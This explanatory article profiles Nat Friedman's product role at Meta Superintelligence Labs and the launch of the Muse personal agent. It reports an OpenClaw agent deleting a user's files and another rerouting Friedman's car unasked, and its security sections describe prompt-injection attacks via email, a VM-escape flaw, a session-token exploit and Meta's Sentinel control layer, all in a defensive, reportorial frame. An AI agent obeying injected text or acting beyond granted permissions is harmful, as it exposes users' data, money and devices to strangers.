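# Nat Friedman as Head of Products and Applied Research at Meta Superintelligence Labs

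## What job was Friedman given at Meta?

Nat Friedman is an American software executive and investor who leads AI products and applied research at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He joined in mid-2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, gathered the company's AI teams into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, runs the division and the group inside it that builds its most advanced models. Friedman's group turns models into products, including the Meta AI chatbot and, since September 2026, a personal agent called Muse.

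Friedman spent most of his career on tools for programmers. In 1999 he and Miguel de Icaza founded Ximian, which wrote desktop programs for the open-source operating system Linux. They later started Xamarin, which made tools for writing mobile apps. Microsoft bought Xamarin in 2016 and two years later put Friedman in charge of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. During his three years there, GitHub introduced Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. He stepped down in November 2021 and turned to investing in AI start-ups, often with the entrepreneur Daniel Gross. His investments included Wang's company, Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, described him as a longtime and active Scale investor who had co-hosted the company's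 security summit in Utah in November 2023. Friedman and Wang therefore had a business connection well before either worked for Zuckerberg.

### Why Meta rebuilt its AI teams

According to Fortune (2025), Meta's newest language models, Llama 4, fell short of expectations in the spring of 2025, critics accused the company of publishing misleading benchmark figures for them, and it kept delaying the largest version, Behemoth. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek already had "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, but Meta had none. Several of the researchers behind Llama had left for competitors. Meta planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on AI data centres that year, so money was not the constraint.

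Meta first tried a smaller reorganisation. In late May it split one large AI organisation into smaller teams, chiefly a products team and a generative AI team called AGI Foundations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work.) FAIR, Meta's long-standing fundamental research laboratory, stayed outside the new structure. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) quoted the executive Chris Cox, who wanted to give each team "more ownership", and noted that a 2023 reshuffle had much the same aim.

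About five weeks later Zuckerberg replaced the arrangement with a far more expensive one. He had tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the AI search company Perplexity, but both turned him down. He then put $14.3 billion into Scale AI for a 49% stake, and Wang came to Meta as part of the deal. Fortune also reported, at second hand, that Meta had put billions into Friedman's venture capital firm to secure his move. Gross, his partner in the firm, had been running Safe Superintelligence and also joined Meta.

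### The memo of 30 June 2025

Zuckerberg announced the new division to staff in a memo that Fortune obtained and printed in full. MSL would include the existing foundations, product and FAIR teams, plus a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Wang would be chief AI officer "and lead MSL". Friedman had joined to "partner with Alex to lead MSL" and would head the work on AI products and applied research, but the memo didn't give him a title.

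In the next sentence of the memo, Zuckerberg wrote, "Nat will work with Connor to define his role going forward." He gave no surname, but he almost certainly meant Connor Hayes, who had been running the AI products group. "His role" could mean Friedman's, in which case he arrived with the job still unsettled, or Hayes's, in which case Friedman was taking over that part of the company and the two men were to work out what remained for Hayes. Hayes soon moved to run Threads, Meta's competitor to X, which fits the second reading but doesn't prove it.

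Zuckerberg said he chose Friedman because Friedman had run GitHub and then a leading AI investment firm, and because he already knew Meta's plans after spending the past year on one of its advisory groups. The memo also listed eleven researchers and engineers from rival laboratories, nearly all of them described by the models they had helped build. Friedman was the only newcomer in the memo assigned to products. Zuckerberg said the Meta AI chatbot already had more than a billion monthly users, but the division lacked a strong new model to run it. He hoped to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", and MSL's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026.

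Friedman announced on social media that his role was to make AI products that billions of people love to use, according to a paraphrase in TBPN Digest's *Nat Friedman officially joins Meta to build AI products for billions* (2025). This description is about consumer software and doesn't mention building the models or running the division.

### The August reorganisation

The first version of MSL lasted seven weeks. On 19 August 2025 Wang sent staff a memo that split the division into four groups, which he said was meant to "accelerate" the work, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) reported. Huang had already reported the plan in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, citing three people familiar with the matter. Business Insider published the text of the memo. Meta did not respond when Goldman (2025) asked it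 to confirm the contents for *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*.

Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* compares the main press reports, and ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* adds detail from Bloomberg. Together they give this structure:

| Group | Work | Head |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Meta's large language models, then including Llama | Alexandr Wang |
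| FAIR | Long-term research | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun heading the fundamental work |
| Products and Applied Research | Turning the other groups' technology into products | Nat Friedman |
| MSL Infra | The computing infrastructure that AI work needs | Aparna Ramani |

"TBD" stands for "to be determined" and began as a placeholder. Wang dissolved AGI Foundations. Its two leaders, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, moved to other projects in the division and reported to him.

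Accounts disagree about who the four group leaders are, but in both versions Friedman leads products and applied research and reports to Wang. Goldman wrote that all four leaders would report to Wang, and included Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher who would lead research as chief scientist. Digitimes and the accounts that follow Bloomberg list Fergus instead of Zhao. They are very probably right. Wang himself heads one of the groups, TBD Lab, so the four leaders cannot all report to him, and Zhao's post looks like a scientific role across the division rather than the leadership of one group. Most of the accounts that leave Zhao out trace back to the same memo, so they are not independent of one another, but the memo itself is what is in dispute.

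According to Capital Brief, The New York Times cited two people with knowledge of the plans in reporting that Friedman and Gross would lead the products group together. Other accounts name only Friedman. Whatever the arrangement was, it did not last long, and in January 2026 Zuckerberg made Gross one of the leaders of Meta Compute, an initiative to build data centres and secure power for them.

"Products" is the easier half of the group's name to define. Huang reports that the team works on products including the Meta AI assistant. According to ETCentric's summary, it makes both consumer and business products, which matters for what happened in 2026. "Applied research" is vaguer. Zuckerberg's June memo uses the phrase without defining it, and neither Goldman nor Capital Brief explains it. Urwin comes closest to defining it in *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, writing that the team would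 work Llama models and AI research into Meta's consumer products. On that reading, applied research is research meant for use in a product, unlike FAIR's long-term projects or TBD Lab's training of frontier models. It is harder to say where adapting a model for a product stops and building the model starts, and this affects how much credit Friedman's group can take for anything Meta releases.

Friedman probably never held half of MSL. Fortune introduced him in July as its co-leader, and seven weeks later he was one of several group heads under Wang, but The Verge had reported in June, before the division existed, that Friedman and Gross would report to Wang. The June memo also gave the top title to Wang alone, and the area it assigned to Friedman, AI products and applied research, became the exact name of his group. The August change therefore probably formalized an existing reporting line.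 Friedman was no longer described as Wang's partner, and he lost whatever informal say over models and research had come with that description, which is impossible to measure from outside. Urwin's page, updated in April 2026, still calls both men "Chief AI Officers", a title that belongs to Wang.

### The personal superintelligence memo

Friedman's products are supposed to serve the idea of "personal superintelligence", the subject of a memo that Zuckerberg put out around the founding of MSL. In a conversation with the podcaster David Senra, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation as *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026), Wang said that he, Friedman and some other colleagues helped write the memo in close discussion with Zuckerberg. They started by asking how to make powerful AI that improves the life of each person who uses it. Wang added that many of the memo's ideas already outlined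 what Muse later became. He did not say who contributed which parts.

Wang could have meant either of two texts from that summer. The staff memo of 30 June uses the phrase "personal superintelligence for everyone", but most of it is about structure and hiring. A blog post, published with an Instagram video and dated by Goldman to July 2025, makes the argument itself. Wang said that the team was already pointing in this direction in June 2025, but his description of the contents fits the blog post far better. July 2025 is therefore the best date for the published text, though drafting presumably began earlier.

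In it Zuckerberg proposed AI that knows its user "deeply", understands their goals and helps achieve them. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, want to direct superintelligence "centrally towards automating all valuable work" and leave humanity living on a dole of its output. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting, and he expected glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears to be one of the main devices. He also warned of "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

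Goldman doubted that any of this was new. She wrote that the framing matches what Meta has always built, consumer products that keep people engaged and so sell advertising, which supplied nearly all of its $46.6 billion in revenue in the latest quarter. Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told her that Meta was set on having the most powerful models, "period". Both can be true, but Goldman's point bears more directly on Friedman. An assistant that serves its user's aims should sometimes get the user off the screen quickly, while a company that sells advertising has reasons to keep the user there. Much of the work of settling that conflict in each product falls to Friedman as head of products.

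Zuckerberg has since restated the vision. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* promises everyone an agent that will work "24/7 on your behalf" on relationships, health, career, finances and more. Fortune (2026) noted that Zuckerberg had made nearly the same pitch in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026, and quoted the scholar Sherry Turkle, who objected that he wants to "delegate things that other people savor". Wang's remark about shared authorship concerns the 2025 memo, and there is no good reason to apply it to the later essays.

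### The job since then

Friedman's responsibilities grew in October 2025, a week after Meta cut hundreds of jobs in the division. Vishal Shah, who had run product at Instagram and then spent four years on Meta's virtual-reality "metaverse", moved to MSL to lead AI product under Friedman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025). Road to VR's *Meta Reportedly Reshapes Metaverse Division Amid Leadership Shifts* reported, from a memo Business Insider obtained, that Shah would oversee the integration of AI across Meta's social apps and Reality Labs, which makes its headsets and glasses. So Friedman became responsible, through Shah, for AI features in products that other executives run. In his own memo on the appointment, quoted in Priya's *Vishal Shah* (2025), Friedman told staff that it was not enough to be an AI team and that "we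 need to be an AI company".

Friedman's group can be confused with other parts of Meta that have similar names. In March 2026 the company planned an "applied AI engineering" organisation to build up the data used in developing models. It works with MSL but is not part of Friedman's group, and its head, Maher Saba, reports to Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth.

A more direct limit on Friedman's job may have come on 28 September 2026, when Meta (2026) announced the Meta Enterprise Platform, a new effort to help businesses use AI, with Chirantan "CJ" Desai joining as its chief. If Friedman's group was responsible for business products in August 2025, Desai now leads much of that work. It is less clear whether any team or product left Friedman's group, but the consumer side of his job is the same either way.

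Friedman's title has never been as consistent as Wang's. In October 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Appoints Indian-Origin Vishal Shah to Lead AI Product Management* followed the Financial Times in calling him Meta's head of AI product, while Road to VR used the broader "MSL head". In late 2026 the usual description is head of product at Meta Superintelligence Labs. "Head of Products and Applied Research" is more exact because it names the group he leads.

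## What consumer products has Meta released under him?

Meta's main AI product was already on the market when Friedman arrived. The company had built the Meta AI chatbot into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and in April 2025 it released the chatbot as a standalone app running on Llama 4. People could type or talk to it, and a "Discover" feed showed conversations that other users had shared. By June reporters were finding medical and legal questions in that feed, apparently from people who didn't realise they were publishing them. Friedman advised Meta during the year it built the app, but he didn't run the work. Zuckerberg claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI in June 2025, but the app was only two months old, so nearly all of them must have used the chatbot inside the older apps.

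The first new consumer product after he took over was Vibes, a feed of short AI-made videos that Meta added to the Meta AI app and website on 25 September 2025. Users can scroll through the feed, write a prompt to make a new video, or change the pictures, music or style of someone else's. They can post the result directly to Instagram or Facebook. For the early version, Meta relied partly on Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, two outside companies whose models generate images and video. OpenAI released Sora, a similar app, five days later.

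Wang announced Vibes. A month earlier, Meta had given Friedman's group the task of turning models into products, so he is responsible for Vibes as an executive, but that doesn't show that the idea was his. Vibes also fits badly with the personal superintelligence memo he had helped write that summer, since an endless feed of videos is much closer to what Meta has always sold.

### Muse Spark and the chatbot

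The biggest change to the chatbot came in April 2026, when Meta replaced the Llama models behind it with Muse Spark. Fortune covered the release in *Meta takes the wraps off Muse Spark* (2026). Muse Spark is a model, so it is the responsibility of Wang's TBD Lab, while Muse, an agent that runs on it, is a product and the responsibility of Friedman's group.

Meta released version 1.1 of Muse Spark in July. In *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, Weiss (2026) tied it to the AI push under Wang. Version 1.3 followed on 2 September and was better at coding and at "agentic" tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions on its own. Wang told Axios that it was "very competitive with frontier models" and that its improvements in usability would help with personal agents (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). Meta launched a personal agent six days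 later.

### How Meta made Muse

Muse began with OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source personal agent, which became popular at the start of 2026. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps, and can answer messages, sort files and watch a calendar around the clock. Many enthusiasts bought a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, just to keep it running.

Wang told David Senra, in the interview that Huxiu republished in Chinese, that Friedman was probably the first person at MSL to use it. By Wang's account, Friedman threw himself into using it, trusted it completely, and was excited and frightened by the results. He told his agent that he wanted to drink more water, and it checked through his cameras whether he was doing so and praised him when he did. Friedman told Wang he thought it was for real. Wang gave that opinion a lot of weight because Friedman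 had a record of finding good products early. He had been one of the first customers of the payments company Stripe and had helped create GitHub Copilot.

Wang then installed OpenClaw himself, with Friedman next to him suggesting what to try. Friedman had written a prompt that told the agent to do a full psychological analysis of its user by asking many rounds of probing questions. The agent had access to Wang's email and many of his photos, and Wang compared the result to three years of therapy in one conversation. For several weeks they spent nearly all their free time with their agents. According to Wallstreetcn's *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw*, Friedman later wrote that he had started using OpenClaw in January and bought several hundred Mac minis for the MSL team.

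In February Wang and Friedman wrote memos for a meeting of Meta's board. Wang argued that a very capable agent looked in many ways like the final form of the consumer product. Friedman wrote two memos, "The Claw's the Law" and "Trust Is a Must", and Wang said their ideas became central to how Meta built Muse. Wang was promoting the product when he said this, but his account is credible because it is specific and because, as Friedman's superior, he could easily have kept the credit. Muse is the Meta AI product with the clearest evidence that Friedman shaped the idea as well as managing the people.

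A team built a prototype in one or two weeks and showed it to the board. Wang said it already had many of the finished product's design choices, but it only occasionally delighted people and failed most of the time. OpenClaw's popularity had peaked and then faded, which he attributed to the same unreliability. Some people at Meta worried that interest in personal agents had already passed, and the rest of the industry was trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding agents. Wang and his colleagues decided that the idea was sound but poorly executed, and they spent about seven months improving the execution.

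The team spent most of that time on measurement. It listed more than a hundred things a good personal agent should be able to do, wrote a test for each, and worked out how to train the model to pass. Each ability had a minimum score for launch and a higher score for doing it well. The team held back many checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) that met the minimum on about eighty abilities but missed it on about twenty. A specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3 was the first to meet every minimum. Meanwhile, Meta watched new users set up Muse from scratch and gave different users different versions of the model to compare their experiences. Small differences in the model mattered a great deal, for instance in whether Muse finished a job or came back to ask when it needed guidance.

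Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that he tests Muse by using it as a mixed martial arts coach, as he had used OpenClaw before Muse worked at all. Cameras in his gym record him, and the agent pulls still frames from the video and comments on his balance and hip position between rounds. The break lasts a minute, so an answer that takes thirty seconds is too slow. Wang said in the same interview that he hadn't known Zuckerberg was using this to evaluate the product.

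Fewer than 200 people worked on Muse, including both the model and the product. Wang said that management deliberately kept other departments from joining, because a product with too many contributors becomes a patchwork of their separate ideas. The figure doesn't show how many of those people worked under Friedman. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents". If the model is tuned ability by ability for one product, it is hard to separate the work of Wang's group from that of Friedman's. Friedman probably did much to set the direction, and model training probably made up a large part of the seven months' work.

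Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’* relayed a report from The Information that Meta was preparing a consumer version of OpenClaw because the original was too complicated for most people. The report cited people familiar with the work. Hatch was very likely a working name for Muse, since the description matches and the report warned that the name might change.

### The launch and the price

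Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026, in the United States only, for iPhone, Android and the web. Its interface looks like a text-message thread. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, users can name their agent, give it an avatar and choose how it talks. Unlike a chatbot that waits after each answer, Muse can keep working on a task for a long time and bring things up unasked. Wang's agent, Oiler, buys him obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan about once a week.

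Each Muse user gets a virtual machine, in effect a private computer in Meta's data centres, with a browser they can watch as Muse works. This is the main practical difference from OpenClaw, which people had to install, connect to a model and secure themselves. Muse also works inside WhatsApp, and it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list. A separate control layer, Sentinel, approves or blocks the actions Muse proposes. By default Meta can use what people ask its models, though users can switch that off, and the company has promised that by the end of 2026 it will offer a confidential version whose contents it cannot see.

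The developer and blogger Manton Reece thought the virtual machine was getting too much praise. In *Muse's mission*, Reece (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work already gave users a server with the same 8 gigabytes, but that hardly anyone knew this and the "Work" label discouraged people from using it for anything else. If he is right, Meta's advantage at launch lay in packaging, which is the part of Muse that most clearly belongs to a products group.

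Muse has a free tier and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month. The free allowance is about 100 million tokens a week, according to ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1. Here's the Operating Manual Nobody Wrote* (2026), an AI-written summary of a newsletter. A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word. An agent uses far more tokens than a conversation does because it rereads its instructions, notes and web pages at almost every step. Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for "the vast majority of users" and that the subscriptions help pay for the computing that heavy users need.

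Muse carries no advertising. At launch, Wang said only that Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Later in September, at Meta's Connect conference, Zuckerberg said Muse would make its users money and that over time Meta would profit by "taking a small fee from transactions". Reece, who quotes the speech, called this a big change for a company that makes money from advertising by holding people's attention, and thought it made privacy even more important.

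A fee would remove much of the conflict Goldman had seen in Meta's plans, because Meta would not lose advertising revenue when its agent finished an errand quickly. But it would create a smaller conflict, because Meta would earn money when Muse bought something and nothing when Muse advised against buying. Meta might also earn more from some shops than from others. How much this matters depends on who pays the fee and whether it varies. Two weeks after launch, Meta had not published a fee schedule.

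### Did Meta copy OpenClaw?

Around 21 September, Ansh Nanda, the co-founder of an AI app company, asked Muse whether it was based on OpenClaw. When Muse replied that it didn't know, Nanda told it to download OpenClaw's public code and compare the files with its own. Muse reported that the match was too close for coincidence. Its home folder had files with the same names, including SOUL.md, MEMORY.md, USER.md and IDENTITY.md, and its SOUL.md was a shortened version of OpenClaw's template, with the main sentences nearly word for word the same. Nanda posted the exchange and described Muse as OpenClaw for ordinary people.

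SOUL.md is a plain text file that sets an agent's personality, tone and limits. OpenClaw's template opens with the statement that the agent isn't a chatbot and is becoming someone. The instructions that follow are to have opinions, skip the flattery and get on with the work, look for an answer before asking, and remember that it is a guest in someone's life. Companion files hold the user's preferences and the agent's long-term memory. The agent reads these files at the start of each session because the model retains nothing from the previous session. An owner can therefore switch models and keep the same assistant, or change its character by editing SOUL.md.

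Friedman answered the next day in a post that gave ClawBeat the headline for *We built muse from scratch, but it is definitely inspired by OpenClaw* (2026). Wallstreetcn reported that he also called Steinberger a genius and said the aim was something like OpenClaw that was safe, easy to use and able to serve billions of people. When someone asked why the file names were the same and the text of SOUL.md nearly so, Friedman did not dispute the similarities. He replied that Meta thought Steinberger had got these things "exactly right", in the wording of ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), which summarises an article in The Decoder.

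Meta did take the file structure and much of the wording. A chatbot's confession is normally poor evidence, since chatbots often agree with whatever a user suggests, but Muse had both sets of files to compare, and the executive in charge of the product defended the result when given a chance to deny it. Meta could still have written all the software itself, which is probably what "from scratch" means, because SOUL.md is a set of instructions that the software reads. Outsiders can't check this because Meta has not released Muse's source code.

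The critics' better complaint is about who invented the design. Wallstreetcn argued that OpenClaw's value lay in how it organised an agent, with personality, user and memory each in a readable file, and that Meta took over this design ready-made. Friedman more or less agreed and praised Steinberger by name, though only after Nanda's post had spread. The critics have little legal basis for complaint, because OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone modify and sell the work, provided that copies of any substantial part keep the copyright notice. Steinberger had also, in a sense, left room for others by joining OpenAI on 15 February, the same month that Meta built its prototype.

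### How many people use it, and Amazon's block

The early figures for Muse are outside estimates and measure different things. The Decoder reported more than 500,000 users and two million prompts in the first week, or about four prompts per user, which suggests that many people were only trying it out. By the twelfth day, an estimated 642,000 people in the United States were using it daily on their phones. The research firm Apptopia estimated about 2.8 million installs over the same twelve days, including nearly 360,000 on 20 September. Muse also passed ChatGPT to reach the top of Apple's American App Store.

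Several headlines reported that Muse's launch beat ChatGPT's by roughly three to one in daily users, based on a comparison with ChatGPT's mobile app. OpenAI released that app in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT launched on the web. Unlike a start-up, Meta also had a large existing audience. Apptopia estimated that more than 95% of early Muse users were also on Facebook and 63% were on Instagram.

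By mid-October, Meta was saying that Muse had millions of users, according to Huxiu. Meta's own count doesn't separate people who use the agent for errands every day from people who opened it once, but the number is large for a product that was less than six weeks old and had launched in only one country.

Amazon blocked Muse from its site within two weeks of the launch, citing the security of customers' data. It had already sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an AI browser that bought things on Amazon for its users. The security concern is reasonable, since an agent that shops for someone has to act inside that person's account. Amazon also has a commercial reason to object, because it sells advertising next to its search results and adverts are no use to an agent. Resy, the restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

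The block also limits what Meta can earn from Muse, which can collect a fee only where it can complete a purchase. Amazon is the largest online shop in the United States. Meta lets outside developers connect their services to Muse, and payments to merchants go through Stripe's Link, which creates a single-use card number so that the shop never sees the real one. That may reassure smaller sellers who want more customers, but Amazon already has plenty, and a safer card number doesn't address its lost advertising.

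## What has he said about the safety of agents and the pace of AI?

Friedman spoke at length about both subjects on 30 April 2026, when he and Daniel Gross joined Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, on stage at the company's annual conference. This was a little over four months before Muse launched, and Meta had not yet announced an agent of its own. In the transcript, Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, his remarks on agents are mostly about OpenClaw and coding tools.

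Patrick Collison asked Friedman to tell the story of how an AI agent got him to drink water. In January, Friedman had set up OpenClaw with Opus, an Anthropic model, connected it to the cameras in his house, and given it his blood tests and DNA data. The agent concluded that he was dehydrated, and he told it to do whatever it took to make him drink. On 29 January it messaged him that it could see him on the camera, that he should walk to the kitchen and drink a bottle of water, and that it would watch to make sure he did. He did so, and the agent sent him a still frame of himself drinking, with the words "Good job". Friedman said he felt that he had done a good job.

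A few days later, Friedman was exchanging voice messages with the agent about sleep while his Tesla drove him home. The agent recommended a magnesium supplement, and then the car turned because the agent had changed its destination to a Whole Foods on the way. He went in and bought the supplement.

John Collison joked that Friedman had built the paperclip maximizer, the AI in a well-known thought experiment that pursues a harmless goal without limit. Friedman wasn't sure that everyone would want this experience. He says he let the agent watch him at home and steer his car but kept it away from his email, though Wang, who also tells the water story, says Friedman trusted it completely.

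### Start safe or start powerful?

John Collison asked how a company could sell something like this to ordinary consumers without hurting them. Friedman said it could start with a perfectly safe product and slowly add abilities, or start with one that can do anything and slowly add safety. He thought "the market has pretty much spoken" in favour of starting with power. As evidence, he said that most people who run coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex switch off the prompts that ask for permission before each action. He admitted that he didn't have the numbers and was relying on the fact that everyone he knew did it.

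This is weak evidence about consumers. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo an agent's mistakes, but a consumer can't take back an email that an agent has sent to their landlord. People may also switch off permission prompts because they find them tedious, not because they trust the agent.

Adding safety gradually also works less well against attackers than against accidents. Friedman compared the approach to improving a self-driving car, which engineers do by making crashes rarer. An error that happens once in a million trips will never affect most drivers. But an attacker looks for the rare case that works and uses it on as many people as possible, so an agent can have an excellent average record and still be easy to exploit.

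Friedman said of the powerful agents, "It's not safe right now." He conceded that he was maybe a little cavalier, but he would not give an agent access to any inbox that strangers could write to. He described a race to ship something just as powerful but safe and reliable enough for people to like. Gross added that since the start of the year, safety fears had begun to limit how quickly large businesses adopted AI.

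### Why email is dangerous

Friedman's rule about inboxes is a defence against prompt injection. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it cannot always tell them apart, so it can mistake a sentence in an email or on a web page for a command. Friedman said that even the most advanced models were still "trivially prompt injectable", and that with one carefully written message he could make someone else's agent send him their personal information or redirect their car.

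Meta has explained the problem using an email assistant as an example. To be really useful, the assistant needs to read text from unknown senders, see private data and use tools without supervision. An attacker needs it to have the same three abilities. Friedman's rule removed the unknown senders and left his agent with the data and the tools.

Meta's own testing supported his warning. The company acknowledged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that its first Muse Spark model, like many competing models, was vulnerable to prompt injection when working as an agent.

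Agents can also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Axios mentioned the incident when Muse launched. Keeping strangers out of an inbox doesn't prevent such mistakes, so a consumer agent also needs safeguards against its own errors.

### How Muse handles a malicious email

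If the user allows it, Muse reads email from anyone, sends replies and buys things, all of which Friedman refused to let his own agent do in April. Friedman had argued for trust in his February memo to the board, but Tarek Sheasha, a software engineer and vice-president at MSL, wrote the detailed public explanation of Muse's security. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) wrote that the team's early experience of handing over its inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". He expected Muse to keep making mistakes and sometimes to be attacked through the data it reads, so the engineers designed the system assuming the agent might be under attack, and tried to limit the harm it could do.

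Meta divides each user's virtual machine in two. Muse works inside a closed compartment with the user's files and its own tools. It can have full administrator rights there, but not on the rest of the machine. The real passwords, the Sentinel control layer and models that look for signs of attack are outside the compartment.

Suppose a user has connected their email and a way to pay, and a stranger sends what looks like an ordinary bill, with text meant to make the agent pay it without question. Muse opens the email inside its compartment. Meta has trained the model to treat such text with caution, and the separate safety models check its inputs and outputs. Either defence might catch the attack, but if both miss it, Muse treats the stranger's payment as part of its job.

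If Muse is hijacked, it can at most propose a payment. It has no card details to send to a stranger because it never sees the user's card number or passwords. Muse works with stand-ins, and when it sends a request to a connected service, Sentinel swaps in the real credential as the request leaves the machine. Purchases go through Link's single-use card numbers.

Sentinel then compares the proposal with the permissions the user has already given. A user can limit these to one service, one transaction or a period of time. If no permission covers the payment, the user gets a request for approval in the app. Meta (2026) said at launch that Muse checks with the user before purchases in any case, and keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do. If the user doesn't recognise the bill and refuses, the attack ends there. The separate machines are meant to limit even a much more successful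 attack to one person.

This answers Friedman's objection better than hoping that the model will never fall for a trick. But Sentinel can only check whether the user has authorised an action, not whether authorising it was wise. People fell for fake invoices long before there were agents, and they may trust a request from their own assistant more than they would have trusted the original email.

Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving them by reflex. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with less risky ones that the user has already authorised. However, a hijacked agent can also take those authorised actions without asking. Programmers who switch off all approval prompts accept much more of this risk.

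### What researchers and Meta's own staff found

Meta opened its bug bounty programme to the public on the day Muse launched. It offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection against one user, and up to $300,000 for the most serious flaws. The top reward is for escaping the virtual machine, because the whole design depends on that isolation.

Meta was still fixing security flaws in Muse shortly before the launch. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that engineers had found several, at least one of which could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. That account of the danger comes from an anonymous Meta employee and internal documents that Koebler saw. The problem reached Zuckerberg, and several security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it.

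An internal post by three Meta executives said that the work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after people had started using Muse. The anonymous employee went further, telling Koebler that Meta had released "half-baked protections" to keep the launch on schedule and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. The post is good evidence of a rush, but the prediction of a breach is one unnamed person's account of what colleagues think. Koebler himself noted that a security push before a big launch isn't unusual.

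On 17 September Meta released a Muse app for the Mac, which can read local files, messages and notes if the user allows it. Four days later an outside security researcher, Patrick Wardle, showed a different weakness. Malicious software already running on the Mac could steal the token Muse uses to verify that commands come from the user. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Meta fixed the app within a day.

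David Singleton, who runs engineering for consumer products at MSL, stressed that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely. Wardle answered that an attacker could trick a user into running the necessary command. Columbus points out that the flaw did not defeat Sentinel or the protections in the cloud. That is true but only partly reassuring, because Meta designed those protections on the assumption that the agent can't be trusted, and a thief with the owner's token can give the agent orders as its owner.

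Columbus also found that when an employee connects a work account to Muse, the employee can see a record of what the agent does, but the company's security staff have no central view of it.

None of these defences stops Meta from looking inside a user's machine. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Singleton told Wired that Meta technically could do so but that company policy forbids it. Meta also says that Muse doesn't share conversations or stored data with its advertising systems. For now, users have to trust the company on both points.

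To solve this, Meta has promised a confidential version for the end of 2026 that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds. Meta does not appear to have released it by early December. Once released, it will prevent Meta from accessing the user's data, but it will do little to prevent prompt injection, because the agent will still have to read email from strangers.

### The slow part of the singularity

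Patrick Collison had opened the conference by saying, half-jokingly, that the singularity began on 1 January 2026. The word usually means the point when AI improves so quickly that nobody can predict what comes next. Friedman agreed that it felt that way, and added that "this is the slow part".

Friedman expected AI progress to speed up sharply once AI systems began improving themselves. He reasoned that people still do much of the work of improving AI models, and that meetings, mistakes and sleep slow them down. He said the main project at every AI lab was to "remove humans from the loop", first by having AI systems do what researchers do now and then by running that work nonstop across whole data centres. He saw nothing new in the principle, since businesses have always tried to automate whatever they do.

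He was much vaguer about dates. He said that even the most pessimistic people in the field expected it to take 15 or 20 years, not 200, but this was his impression of their views and he cited no survey. He expected "perpetual future shock" for a number of years, with periods of chaos.

Some of his confidence came from his own tinkering. He bought a used skin scanner on eBay for a few thousand dollars, but it came without the hardware key its software needed. Claude Code worked out how the device operated, read the academic papers on the technique and wrote new software for about $100 worth of tokens. (The transcript attributes this story to John Collison, but Gross later teases Friedman about the purchase.) Friedman concluded that every piece of hardware would become an accessory to its owner's AI. If he is right, prompt injection would become more dangerous, because a hijacked agent could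 operate whatever its owner has connected.

The chaos he had in mind was mostly hacking. AI models had recently found decades-old bugs in OpenBSD and the Linux kernel, two widely studied open-source systems. Companies used to hire experts occasionally to attack their software to find weaknesses, and Friedman said they would now have to do this continuously. He said "stuff's going to get hacked constantly" at first, but he expected defenders to win in the end because they can test a program with AI before they release it.

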